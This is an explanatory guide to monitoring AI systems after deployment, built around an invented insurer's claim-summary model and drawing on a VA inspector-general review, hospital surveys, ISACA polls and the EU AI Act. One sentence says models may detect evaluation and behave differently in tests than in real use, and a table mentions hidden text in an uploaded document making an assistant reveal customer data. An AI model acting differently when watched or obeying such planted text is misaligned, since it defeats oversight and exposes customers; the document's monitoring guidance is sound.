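# Practical guidance for organisations monitoring the AI systems they use

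## What monitoring an AI system in use involves

Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement or information gathering about an AI system after it has entered real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats a system as deployed once it is in at least partial working operation, so a pilot in one department counts. Monitoring can be continuous, as when software records every response time, or occasional, as when a manager reads fifty outputs once a month. It covers the system and the components around it, but not surveys of how many firms have adopted AI.

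European law supplies names for the two organisations most closely involved. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, describes a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, private use aside. One company can be both, for instance when it commissions a system and puts it into service under its own brand. (The wording predates the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July.)

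The example from here on is an invented insurer that uses a supplier's language model, a program that produces text in answer to a request, to summarise 10,000 claims a week. The supplier is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. Each summary condenses a file of forms, letters and reports, and claims staff act on the summaries. A review at launch found a material error in 2% of them, meaning an error that could change the decision on the claim, such as a wrong date of loss. At that rate, about 200 summaries a week contain a material error from the start, and the insurer has accepted that, knowingly or not. It cannot tell from the launch review whether the rate will still be 2% six months later.

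### Why testing before launch is not enough

A language model can give different answers to the same request, partly by design. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or word fragments, and the software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most likely candidate. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why outputs can still differ at zero. A server processes many customers' requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and because computers round as they go, the order affects the total. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, but it returns 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from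 itself before adding 0.1. Such a difference can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, measured how much this affects office work similar to the insurer's. He wrote 70 requests, each asking whether the documents for a blood glucose meter met a stated requirement. He sent each request, unchanged, to fourteen commercial services (seven current models, each through two routes), five times on each of two days. In twelve of the fourteen services the verdict changed on at least one request, and in the least stable it changed on 18 of the 70 within a single day. The cited passages changed more often than the verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5, reached through its developer's own service, changed its verdict on 11 requests and the passages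 it cited on 23. Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts stayed the same within each day but changed from one day to the next on one or two requests, so a one-day test would have rated them stable. Suzuki measured reproducibility, not accuracy, and he compares these services with a deterministic alternative that his company built.

This variation does not by itself raise the insurer's error rate, which could stay at 2% for months while the summaries that contain errors change from run to run. But it makes single cases poor evidence, so the insurer has to look at rates over a sample. If a handler reruns a faulty summary and gets a clean one, the system has not improved, and if one summary looks different after a software update, the update may not be the cause.

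Conditions in real use also differ from those in the test. Rao and colleagues note that most evaluations before launch take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the range of interactions that follow. If the insurer ran its review in a quiet spring, it could infer little from the 2% figure about the thousands of flood claims, with handwritten inventories and photographs of receipts, that arrive after a winter storm. Handlers who opened the original file in the first weeks may also have stopped doing so by the autumn. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, add that performance may shift when someone connects a system to another tool, such as a web browser. There is some evidence that models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in a test than in real use.

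The supplier can also change the product. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses its title to mean changes in behaviour that a supplier makes without disclosing them against a named version and date. A supplier can change behaviour without altering the model itself, by rewriting the standing instructions that accompany every request, replacing a safety filter, or sending some requests to a different model. The product can also change while its name stays the same. The name "deepseek-chat" was kept for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. All nine providers examined in the paper offered dated or otherwise versioned names, which a customer can ask for. Only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently stood for, and none gave outsiders a way to verify that the system they were using was the one in the published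 safety evaluations.

It is harder to establish how often such changes happen, because outsiders have to infer them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses through which customers' software reaches a model) for more than four months. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the service assigned to the first piece of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over neighbouring 24-hour periods and flagged only jumps far outside an endpoint's usual range. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and none appeared on OpenAI's own endpoints.

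No supplier confirmed a change. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it works only where a service returns probabilities. A flagged change therefore gives the insurer a reason to check its summaries again, but does not prove that they have become worse.

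### The basic vocabulary

The 2% from the launch review is the insurer's *baseline*, the performance level it compares later results with. To measure the rate again, it needs *ground truth*, the correct answer used to judge an output. Here that is an experienced handler's reading of the claim file. Establishing ground truth often takes a lot of staff time. At ten minutes a file, checking all 10,000 summaries would occupy more than forty full-time staff every week. The insurer would then have little reason to use the model, so it has to check samples instead.

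*Drift* is a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or accuracy, and one can change without the others. The storm changes the inputs, but the summaries may remain as accurate as before. A supplier's update may make every summary shorter without making any of them wrong. Accuracy has drifted only if the error rate differs from 2% by more than chance would explain.

A *log* is a time-stamped record of a system's inputs, outputs, actions or changes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that it also include the model version and configuration settings. Suzuki's results suggest also recording the service through which each request was sent. With the same version of Claude Haiku 4.5 and the same settings, the cited passages changed on 11 of 70 requests through the developer's own service and on one through Amazon's. Without such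 entries, the insurer could see in June that its summaries had deteriorated but could not find out what was different in May.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an AI system might write in a claim summary that a customer's insurance policy had lapsed when it was still in force. The claims handler remembers the customer, checks the file, finds the mistake and pays the claim. If the handler had refused the claim, the same fault would have contributed to an AI incident, which is an event in which an AI system's use or failure contributes to harm (official definitions differ on the details). The organisation can learn about the fault from the near miss without the customer being harmed, but only if the handler reports it.

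### Who can see what

Almost nobody outside the insurer would learn of that near miss. Sidhu and colleagues observe that no single actor can see every possible sign of harm from an AI system, and the insurer's case shows how different actors see different signs.

The insurer has the claim files, the summaries, the staff decisions and the complaints that followed, so it can establish whether a summary was right and whether a mistake reached a customer. But it cannot inspect the model or the supplier's standing instructions and filters, and it does not know whether the supplier's other clients are having the same trouble.

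The supplier knows which version is running and what changed recently, and it can notice a fault that affects many customers at once. But it does not normally have the insurer's ground truth, so a fluent, well-formed summary with the wrong date of loss looks like a success from its side. Privacy commitments to business customers may also limit what the supplier can examine or share. Automated detection misses some incidents even in suppliers' own services. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The AI Act's term "post-market monitoring system" covers only providers' activities, so a supplier can truthfully say it has one even if nobody is checking the insurer's summaries.

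Regulators depend largely on what organisations report and what the law lets them demand. Under the AI Act, an event is a "serious incident" only if certain kinds of harm have occurred, so the handler's near miss would not qualify. Stein and Dunlop wrote in 2024 that most governments did not know whether bodies such as courts and utility companies were using AI. Testing a product from outside is of limited help because, as Abraham and Bucknall point out, a regulator observing a public chatbot cannot reliably infer how the supplier has configured the version it sells to businesses.

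Public incident databases cover the widest range of cases, but in the least detail. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that gathers cases from the news media. Both can show when similar failures occur in several industries. Neither will include an underpaid claim that no one publicised, and a customer who is paid £400 too little may never learn that a language model was involved.

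### Six categories of monitoring

An organisation might monitor more than the accuracy of summaries. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, drawing on workshops and a literature review. The workplace examples below are illustrations.

| Category | What it measures | Workplace example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | The insurer compares a sample of summaries with the claim files |
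| Operations | Whether the infrastructure delivers a consistent service | A call centre records outages and delays in its transcription tool |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | A hospital counts how often doctors edit an AI-drafted letter before they sign it |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | A bank tests whether hidden text in an uploaded document can make its assistant reveal customer data |
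| Compliance | Whether the system adheres to laws, standards and internal rules | An employer checks that job applicants still receive the required notice about automated screening |
| Large-scale impacts | Effects that spread well beyond individual users | A benefits agency compares refusal rates between groups of claimants before and after it introduced a scoring tool |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. When a handler accepts a wrong summary without opening the file, the error is a failure of functionality, and the handler's trust in the summary is a matter of human factors. If the insurer measured only the error rate, it would not notice that staff had stopped checking, and the same 2% error rate does more damage when they have.

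### From a general duty to an instruction

Consider the sentence "monitor performance regularly". Nobody at the insurer could object to it, and nobody could carry it out either. One manager might comply by glancing at a chart of response times each quarter, another by rereading files every Friday, and the sentence gives no ground for preferring one to the other. Working guidance, by contrast, is specific enough to say who checks what, how often, against which threshold, and what follows. For the insurer it might read:

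> Every Monday the claims quality manager draws 200 of the previous week's summaries at random. An experienced handler who did not work on those claims compares each summary with its file and records every summary that contains a material error. If nine or more summaries contain one, the manager tells the head of claims the same day. Staff then read the full file before deciding any claim, and the manager asks the supplier what has changed. Staff use the summaries again once the head of claims has reviewed the cause and approved the results of a fresh sample.

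At the baseline error rate of 2%, a weekly sample of 200 summaries contains four faulty ones on average. Chance alone produces nine or more, enough to trigger an alarm, in about one week in fifty, or roughly one false alarm a year. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the count would reach nine in about two weeks out of five, and the insurer would have nearly a 90% chance of an alarm within four weeks. Each week at the doubled rate adds some 200 extra faulty summaries, so an insurer that checked only once a quarter could accumulate 2,600 of them between checks.

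At ten minutes a file, the weekly check takes about 33 hours, close to one person's full working week. Reviewers would catch a change sooner with a larger sample, which would take more time to check, or with a lower threshold, which would cause more false alarms. The weekly check could also miss errors confined to a small group of claims. If one claim in a hundred arrives in a language other than English, a sample of 200 will contain about two of them, and the summaries of those claims could be badly wrong for months without the count reaching nine.

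## Evidence that many organisations lack working monitoring

### Two chat tools at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national health service for former members of the armed forces through its Veterans Health Administration (VHA). By late 2025 its clinicians were using two AI chat tools with patients, and the department had nothing like the insurer's weekly check on either. Its inspector general, an internal watchdog that publishes its findings, opened a review in October 2025. The inspectors thought one problem urgent enough to announce early, and in January they issued a memorandum warning of a risk to patient safety, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The full findings, published in June in the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence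 Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), describe the position up to early February.

The tools are VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Staff may enter patient information into both. For example, a clinician can paste in the transcript of a consultation, add a prompt asking for a visit note, and copy the result into the patient's health record, where the next doctor may rely on it. Both tools are general-purpose, and one of the department's AI leaders told the inspectors that they were "not purpose-built as clinical solutions".

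The department could not tell the inspectors how much the tools were used for clinical work, because it had no way to measure this. The inspectors relied on indirect signs instead. Two internal discussion sites about AI had 10,997 and 4,835 active users over 90 days, although reading a forum does not show that someone used a chat tool on a patient's file. Two employees had also built an app for sharing prompts with colleagues. The inspectors classed 79 of its 135 prompts as clinical (56 for writing notes, 17 for summarising and 6 for other purposes). The department did not review these prompts centrally or evaluate their output. Without a count of AI-written notes, it could not draw a random sample and work out an error rate, as the insurer does.

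The notes also carried no label. If a software update had made one of the tools more likely to leave drug allergies out of a summary, and someone had noticed, the department would still have had no list of the records to recheck.

Staff report medical errors and near misses through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which the department shares with the Defense Health Agency, the military's healthcare body. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. The tools may have caused no problems, but it is equally possible that staff missed problems or filed them under another heading. The AI lead at the department's National Center for Patient Safety said misfiling was quite possible, because a safety manager may classify an event by what happened to the patient and never record that a chat tool wrote the note. The centre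 had asked the Defense Health Agency in 2025 to add AI to the system's menu of causes, but had received no formal decision.

To illustrate the errors the department might be missing, the inspectors cited a study of AI-written clinical documentation. The study found invented content at a rate of 1.5%, and its researchers judged 44% of those inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The tool also left out 3.5% of the sentences that held relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. The department's own rates would depend on its prompts and models. The inspectors describe no case in which the department's tools harmed a patient, but they found that the department was in no position to know how often its tools made such errors or whether they had caused harm.

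The department's structure partly explains this. Two small teams, the National AI Institute (with a staff of three) and the office of the chief AI officer, led its work on AI in healthcare. They worked together informally, and neither coordinated with the patient safety centre when the department introduced the chat tools for clinical use. The centre's AI lead recalled a single meeting about AI with the digital health office and some unsuccessful attempts to make contact. The VA Office of Inspector General concluded in January that the health administration had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI.

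In Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*, a department official responded at the time that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care. Clinicians who read their drafts carefully will catch many mistakes, but nobody was measuring how carefully they read. And if a doctor corrects a wrong dose without reporting it, nobody learns that the same prompt is producing the same wrong dose in another clinic.

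### The scribe that did get safeguards

The same department was piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note. It classed the scribe as "high-impact", a federal category covering AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on areas such as health. The obligations for high-impact AI include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued performance monitoring, staff training and additional human oversight. The department did not class the chat tools as high-impact, so these obligations did not apply to them, even though 56 of the 79 clinical prompts asked for a clinical note, which is what the scribe produces.

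When the VA Office of Inspector General asked why, the department's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed the responsibility of the individual user. The inspectors called the analogy flawed because a search engine finds links to websites, whereas a chat tool composes new text that can go straight into a medical record. One leader described the department's position as pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". This was partly consistent with federal policy, since the White House memorandum that sets out the safeguards also tells agencies to remove needless bureaucracy. But the department does not seem to have been sparing with the label, which by Nextgov's count it had applied to 215 of the 367 AI uses in its 2025 inventory.

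The disagreement comes down to what one classifies. The department judged the scribe by its use in the clinic and the chat tools by their general character, and a general-purpose tool will nearly always look harmless on that test. The inspectors looked at the prompts. They did not test whether the scribe's safeguards catch errors, however, so the comparison establishes that the department gave two similar uses unequal protection, and leaves open how much safer the scribe is. (They had also used Copilot Chat themselves, to go through interview transcripts and documents. They used standardised prompts that had been through peer review, and checked the output against the source material, which is more or less what they found missing in the clinics.)

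They made three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health, who heads the health administration. The first was to review how staff use the chat tools, define which clinical uses are allowed and who oversees them, and plan how to reduce the risks. The second was to evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should be adapted for the chat tools. The third was to make sure that existing patient safety programmes monitor AI-related risks and that staff are trained to recognise and report them.

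The Under Secretary agreed in principle with the recommendation on permissible uses and fully with the other two. The target date for all three is April 2027, fifteen months after the January warning. A working group will write guidance on testing before deployment, continued monitoring and penalties for inappropriate use. The patient safety centre has already gained a seat on the subcommittee that assesses AI and supplied safety material for the launch of new AI tools. It also plans to add an AI category in a coming update of the reporting system. The published plan names the bodies that will write the guidance, but it does not yet specify who will check the notes, how many they will check, or what error rate would lead the department to withdraw a tool.

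### How many hospitals monitor their models

The department is one very large organisation and may be unusual. The best recent figures on a whole sector also come from American healthcare. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed a survey that the American Hospital Association ran between April and September 2024. The association asked every hospital in the country for a response from whoever knew most about its health technology. Of 4,376 non-federal general hospitals, a group that excludes veterans' hospitals, 2,253 replied, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct for lower response rates among some kinds of hospital.

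Hospitals use predictive models to estimate things such as a patient's risk of falling or of returning to hospital after discharge. Among surveyed hospitals that used these models, 53.3% monitored most or all of them after deployment, while 46.7% monitored some, few or none. More hospitals (65.6%) had evaluated the accuracy of most or all of their models with their own patients' data. Nearly a third did not consistently carry out any of the three checks in the survey (accuracy, bias and monitoring after deployment).

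*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, a separate analysis of hospital data, reports that 58.1% of hospitals that had adopted machine learning were monitoring it in 2024. This group is narrower than hospitals using any predictive model, but a little over half is a reasonable summary for both.

Even that figure probably overstates the extent of working monitoring. One employee at each hospital reported what proportion of its models it monitored, but the survey didn't specify what counted as monitoring, so a weekly check and a yearly one would count the same. However, the 46.7% includes hospitals that did monitor some of their models, perhaps the most important ones. The data are also more than two years old, and hospitals may have improved since.

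The survey bears on generative AI only indirectly. In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals had a large language model built into their electronic health records, and another 24.7% planned to have one within a year. Hospitals already used to monitoring were not noticeably more likely to have adopted generative AI. Among users of predictive models, 40.4% of the hospitals that monitored most or all of them had adopted it, against 39.4% of the rest. These figures imply that about 46% of the model-using hospitals that already had generative AI did not consistently monitor their predictive models.

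Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that had generative AI or planned to have it within a year. After adjusting for size, ownership and other characteristics, they found that hospitals that carried out all three checks were 12.1 percentage points less likely to have it already than those that carried out one. The researchers suspect that hospitals often take what their records supplier offers, regardless of how well they can evaluate it. Nearly half of the hospitals that used Epic, the market leader, had adopted generative AI, compared with about one in six of those that used Oracle. If the researchers are right, many hospitals are like the insurer, with a model from a supplier that does not have their ground truth.

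### Whether anyone could stop a faulty system

Monitoring is of little use if nobody can act on an alarm. The insurer's procedure makes this easy, because the head of claims only has to send staff back to the full files. An organisation whose AI system issues refunds or alters records by itself needs someone with the authority and technical access to switch it off.

ISACA (2026), an international association for professionals in IT audit, security and related fields, asked more than 3,400 people working in those fields how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Fifty-six per cent did not know, 32% thought it could be done within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. Forty-three per cent had high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leaders or a regulator, while 27% had little or none.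 One in five did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm.

ISACA has a commercial interest in such results. It sells courses and professional credentials in AI audit, AI security management and AI risk, and it advertises them in the announcements that carry the figures. That is no reason to suppose the numbers are wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the wording around them. The European results, for instance, appeared under the headline ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* (2026). What the poll found is that 59% of 681 individuals in Europe did not know. A privacy officer can be ignorant of a shutdown procedure that the operations team rehearses every month, and a large company may employ several of the respondents. (The European figures are a part of the same poll, so they do not confirm it independently.)

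The answers are still worrying because one would expect these respondents to know. Auditors and security staff are among the first people a manager would call when an AI system misbehaves, and a procedure they have never heard of may not help much in an emergency. But the poll measures how prepared respondents think their organisations are, so it does not establish how many organisations sample their outputs or how many could stop a system within the hour.

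### Evidence from public incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined how 480 AI incidents from 2020 to 2026 were discovered. The organisation's own monitoring had detected 24 of them. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings had revealed the other 456. The paper selected these incidents from the 1,365 records then in the AI Incident Database by excluding scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases of little relevance.

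The researchers then used automated text analysis to code each incident against several sets of rules, including Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. They coded 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5%) as compliant or partly compliant with Article 72, compared with about 24 of the other 456 (5.3%). They suggest that internal monitoring may be the most effective single measure an organisation can take, but caution that the comparison cannot prove cause and effect.

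To decide whether an incident complied with Article 72, the researchers looked for words in the reports that suggested monitoring and also considered how the incident was discovered. Suppose an insurer and a rival run identical weekly checks. The insurer's check catches a fault on Monday, but a journalist hears of the same fault at the rival on Sunday and publishes it. The insurer's incident is recorded as internally detected, which already counts as evidence of monitoring. The rival's incident counts only if the press coverage mentions its checks. The method itself therefore creates part of the gap in measured compliance between internally and externally detected incidents. The paper's significance test doesn't correct for this, because it can only rule out chance.

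A second comparison in the paper fits this reading. The researchers coded how well each incident aligned with five elements of NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, one of which is monitoring. Alignment was high or moderate in 95.8% of internally detected incidents, against 58.1% of the rest. The gap is much smaller when the rating depends mostly on other things, such as whether the organisation withdrew the system.

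The sample is also biased, because faults that an organisation finds early and repairs quietly never reach a public database. This means 24 out of 480 is not a reliable estimate of the share of AI faults that organisations find themselves. The few organisations that detect a problem internally and then let it become known may be unusually well run in other respects. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

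The paper's treatment of missing information is less careful. A journalist who writes about a chatbot's bad advice has little reason to describe the company's quality checks, so a news story that doesn't mention monitoring is weak evidence that the company had none. Yet the paper codes 77.1% of incidents as non-compliant with Article 72 because they show no evidence of monitoring, even though it has a separate category for insufficient evidence. One of its tables lists continuous monitoring systems as "absent" in 90.6% of incidents. The incidents also go back to 2020, but the EU did not adopt the Act until June 2024, so at first there was no Article 72 to comply with. "Compliance" here can only mean that public reports contain signs of the kind of monitoring Article 72 requires.

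The study supports the more modest conclusion that outsiders are usually the first to notice the AI failures that become public. In these cases, the news came more often from a customer or a reporter than from the organisation's own systems, where a manager might expect to hear of it.

### Missing monitoring and missing guidance

An organisation may fail to monitor because nobody has told it how, because it lacks the staff to read files, because it assumes that the supplier is monitoring, or because it has never decided that the system needs monitoring. The hospital survey did not ask for reasons, so its 46.7% figure cannot be attributed to poor guidance.

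The veterans' department is a useful test because it already knew in outline what monitoring involves. It had a list of safeguards and was applying them to the scribe. Outside advice was also available. In September 2025, for example, the Joint Commission, which accredits the department's hospitals, recommended continued quality monitoring and confidential reporting of AI-related safety events. The department lacked finished instructions for the chat tools, because its paper on the appropriate use of VA GPT in clinical settings was still a draft. But finishing the paper would have changed little as long as the department's leaders regarded the tools as search engines, and classifying them that way did more damage than the lack of instructions.

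*Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official documents on AI scribes in healthcare, provides direct evidence of missing guidance. Some documents, such as NHS England's, require organisations that adopt a scribe to produce a safety case, a log of hazards and "monitoring frameworks". Others, from medical device regulators such as Health Canada, treat monitoring as a task that continues throughout a product's life. Neither kind of document consistently specifies which errors in a note to measure, or how far quality may fall before someone must escalate the problem. The trigger for reporting an error in an AI-written note is also poorly defined. A hospital could follow such a document and still not know whether three faulty notes in a hundred are reason to email the supplier or to switch the scribe off.

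Organisations can also lack internal instructions. ISACA's full poll results, *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), show that 39% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system. Thirty-eight per cent reported a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% the year before, and a quarter reported no active policy. The rise is encouraging, but even a comprehensive policy may contain only general instructions such as "monitor performance regularly".

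## What existing laws, standards and guides ask for

An organisation whose policy is only to "monitor performance regularly" might hope to find a better one in a law, a standard or an official guide. To be usable as it stands, the text would have to specify who checks, what they check, how often, against which threshold, and what happens next, as the insurer's Monday procedure does.

These laws, standards and guides differ in legal force. The EU's AI Act is binding, and once its duties for deployers apply, a company that neglects them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has written a non-binding guide to the Act's monitoring rules. In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 (2025) from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) binds federal agencies. It sets out the "high-impact" safeguards that the Department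 of Veterans Affairs applied to its scribe but not to its chat tools. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) and ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, are both voluntary, although a customer can make certification to the ISO standard a condition of a contract.

Australia has a technical standard for AI in its government agencies. *Statement 37* covers setting up monitoring and *Statement 38* covers carrying it out. A separate *Guidance for AI adoption* is meant for organisations in general. Some sectors have their own guides. American hospitals have one from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies. Norway's directorate of health, Helsedirektoratet, has published advice for health services, and police forces in England and Wales have the College of Policing's *Ongoing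 monitoring*. Financial regulators have rules on model risk, the risk of losses from a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. Canada's Guideline E-23 (2025) is among the newest of these rules.

| Text | Who checks | What | How often | Threshold | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 (deployers) | The deployer, with trained overseers | Operation, on the basis of the provider's instructions | Left to the instructions | A suspected risk to health, safety or rights | Inform provider and authority, suspend use |
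| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 (providers) | The provider | Performance and continued compliance | Throughout the system's lifetime | A "serious incident" for reports, otherwise none | Report to the authority |
| AESIA | A named person for each task | Errors, inputs, infrastructure, users, security | Set for each task in the plan | Example ranges, such as 0–10% errors | Alert, investigation, incident report |
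| NIST framework | Roles the organisation defines | Behaviour in production | The organisation decides | The organisation decides | Override, incident response, shutdown |
| OMB M-25-21 | The agency | Performance, security, adverse impacts | "Periodic" | None | Mitigate, or stop if safeguards are missing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Roles the organisation assigns | The organisation decides | The organisation decides | The organisation decides | Corrective action |
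| *Statement 37* and *Statement 38* | The agency and its operators | Twelve criteria, from drift to cost | "Periodically" | The agency defines one per alert level | Alert named people, intervene |
| *Guidance for AI adoption* | An accountable person | Metrics tied to identified risks | Regular review cycles | The organisation defines shutdown criteria | Documented response |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | The hospital, with its supplier | Quality, outcomes, errors | In proportion to risk | None | Report to leaders and supplier |
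| Helsedirektoratet | The organisation | Inputs, new versions, clinical outcomes | "Periodic" | None | Investigate |
| College of Policing | A product manager | Drift, bias, known weaknesses | Regular intervals, in proportion to risk | The force defines it | Review, retest, retrain, return to ethics committee |
| Guideline E-23 | Roles the institution assigns | Model performance | In proportion to risk | The institution defines it | Escalate |

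### The EU's AI Act

Article 26 sets out the duties of organisations that deploy high-risk systems. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use, assign people with suitable training and authority to oversee the system, and monitor its operation on the basis of the instructions. It must keep the system's automatically generated logs that are under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay. It must report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider.

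This answers "what happens next" more firmly than most texts do, because it orders the deployer to stop. How to monitor, however, depends on the provider's instructions. Under Article 13, these must state the accuracy a deployer can expect and any maintenance the system needs, including how often. The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants could tell a recruiter to reread fifty rejected applications each month and report back if more than three deserved an interview. But it could also write something like "monitor performance regularly", which wouldn't help the employer. Even a careful provider doesn't know who applies to a particular employer, or how well that employer's recruiters spot mistakes.

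Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system too, by collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's lifetime to check whether it still complies with the Act. Some of this data may come from deployers, who must inform the provider "where relevant" under Article 26. An employer that has corrected forty bad rankings could reasonably read this as a duty to report all of them, or only the worst. Providers must also report serious incidents to the market surveillance authorities (*Article 73*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

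These requirements apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not claims handling. The insurer's summaries would therefore probably fall outside Article 26 even if the company operated in the EU, although a wrong summary can cost a customer as much as a wrong price. As with the veterans' chat tools, the safeguards depend on how someone classifies the system.

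### Which dates apply after the 2026 amendment

Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union postponed many of them, including Article 26, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

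Providers' duties under Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and most of the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until the later dates. Authorities can probably enforce little before then.

Systems already on the market have a further exemption. If a company starts selling a CV-sorting tool in March 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will not apply to that tool in December or later unless its design changes significantly. According to the European Union's explanation of the amendment, the exemption extends to later copies of the same type and model. So a private employer could buy the tool in 2029 and have no monitoring duty under Article 26. For systems intended for public authorities, both provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030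 in any case.

A significant redesign ends the exemption, and the supplier will know about it before the employer does. Suppliers rarely let customers verify which version they are using, so an employer could take on a legal duty without noticing. An employer would be sensible to ask the supplier in writing when the tool first went on sale, and to include a contract term requiring notice of any design change.

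The Commission has not yet produced much of the promised help. The original Act required it to adopt a binding template for the provider's monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. The amendment removed that requirement on the grounds that providers needed flexibility to design monitoring that suits their organisation. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first postponed rules take effect, to publish guidance with a voluntary template.

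The European Commission's guidance on serious incidents is further along. The Commission released a draft and a reporting form for comment on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft in an overview written after the July amendment.

Deployers may gain more from a small change to Article 96, which lists the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines. The list now includes Article 26, so the Commission should eventually advise deployers on monitoring. The amendment sets no deadline for that advice, though it sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety law.

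Technical standards could also have supplied detail, because the Act presumes that a system complies if it meets a standard the EU has officially recognised. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. That standard covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, so it too is for suppliers.

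One part of the amendment already helps deployers check for bias. A benefits agency that wants to compare refusal rates between ethnic groups needs to know its claimants' ethnicity, which European data protection law treats as a special category of data whose use it strictly limits. Since 27 July 2026, the Act has allowed deployers to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination. The agency must first establish that other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would not be good enough. It must also restrict access, pass the data to nobody else, and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The provision does not require deployers to look for bias, but it removes a legal obstacle that gave them a good reason not to.

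### Spain's guide to post-market monitoring

AESIA's guide, dated 10 December 2025, comes closest to practical guidance. It grew out of a Spanish pilot scheme in which companies tried out the Act's requirements under official supervision. It is written mainly for providers, but deployers can copy the format of its monitoring plan, where each entry describes a task and its purpose, how often to do it, who is responsible, and how to record the result. The guide reproduces Article 72 as it stood before the amendment, so the date it gives for the template is no longer correct.

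The guide distinguishes data from indicators. A blood sugar reading of 115 mg/dL is data. It becomes an indicator when the organisation sets an acceptable range and decides what a reading outside that range means. In the guide's example, the range is 70 to 99 mg/dL, and a reading outside it means that someone should examine the patient's condition in depth. By this standard, many management dashboards contain no indicators.

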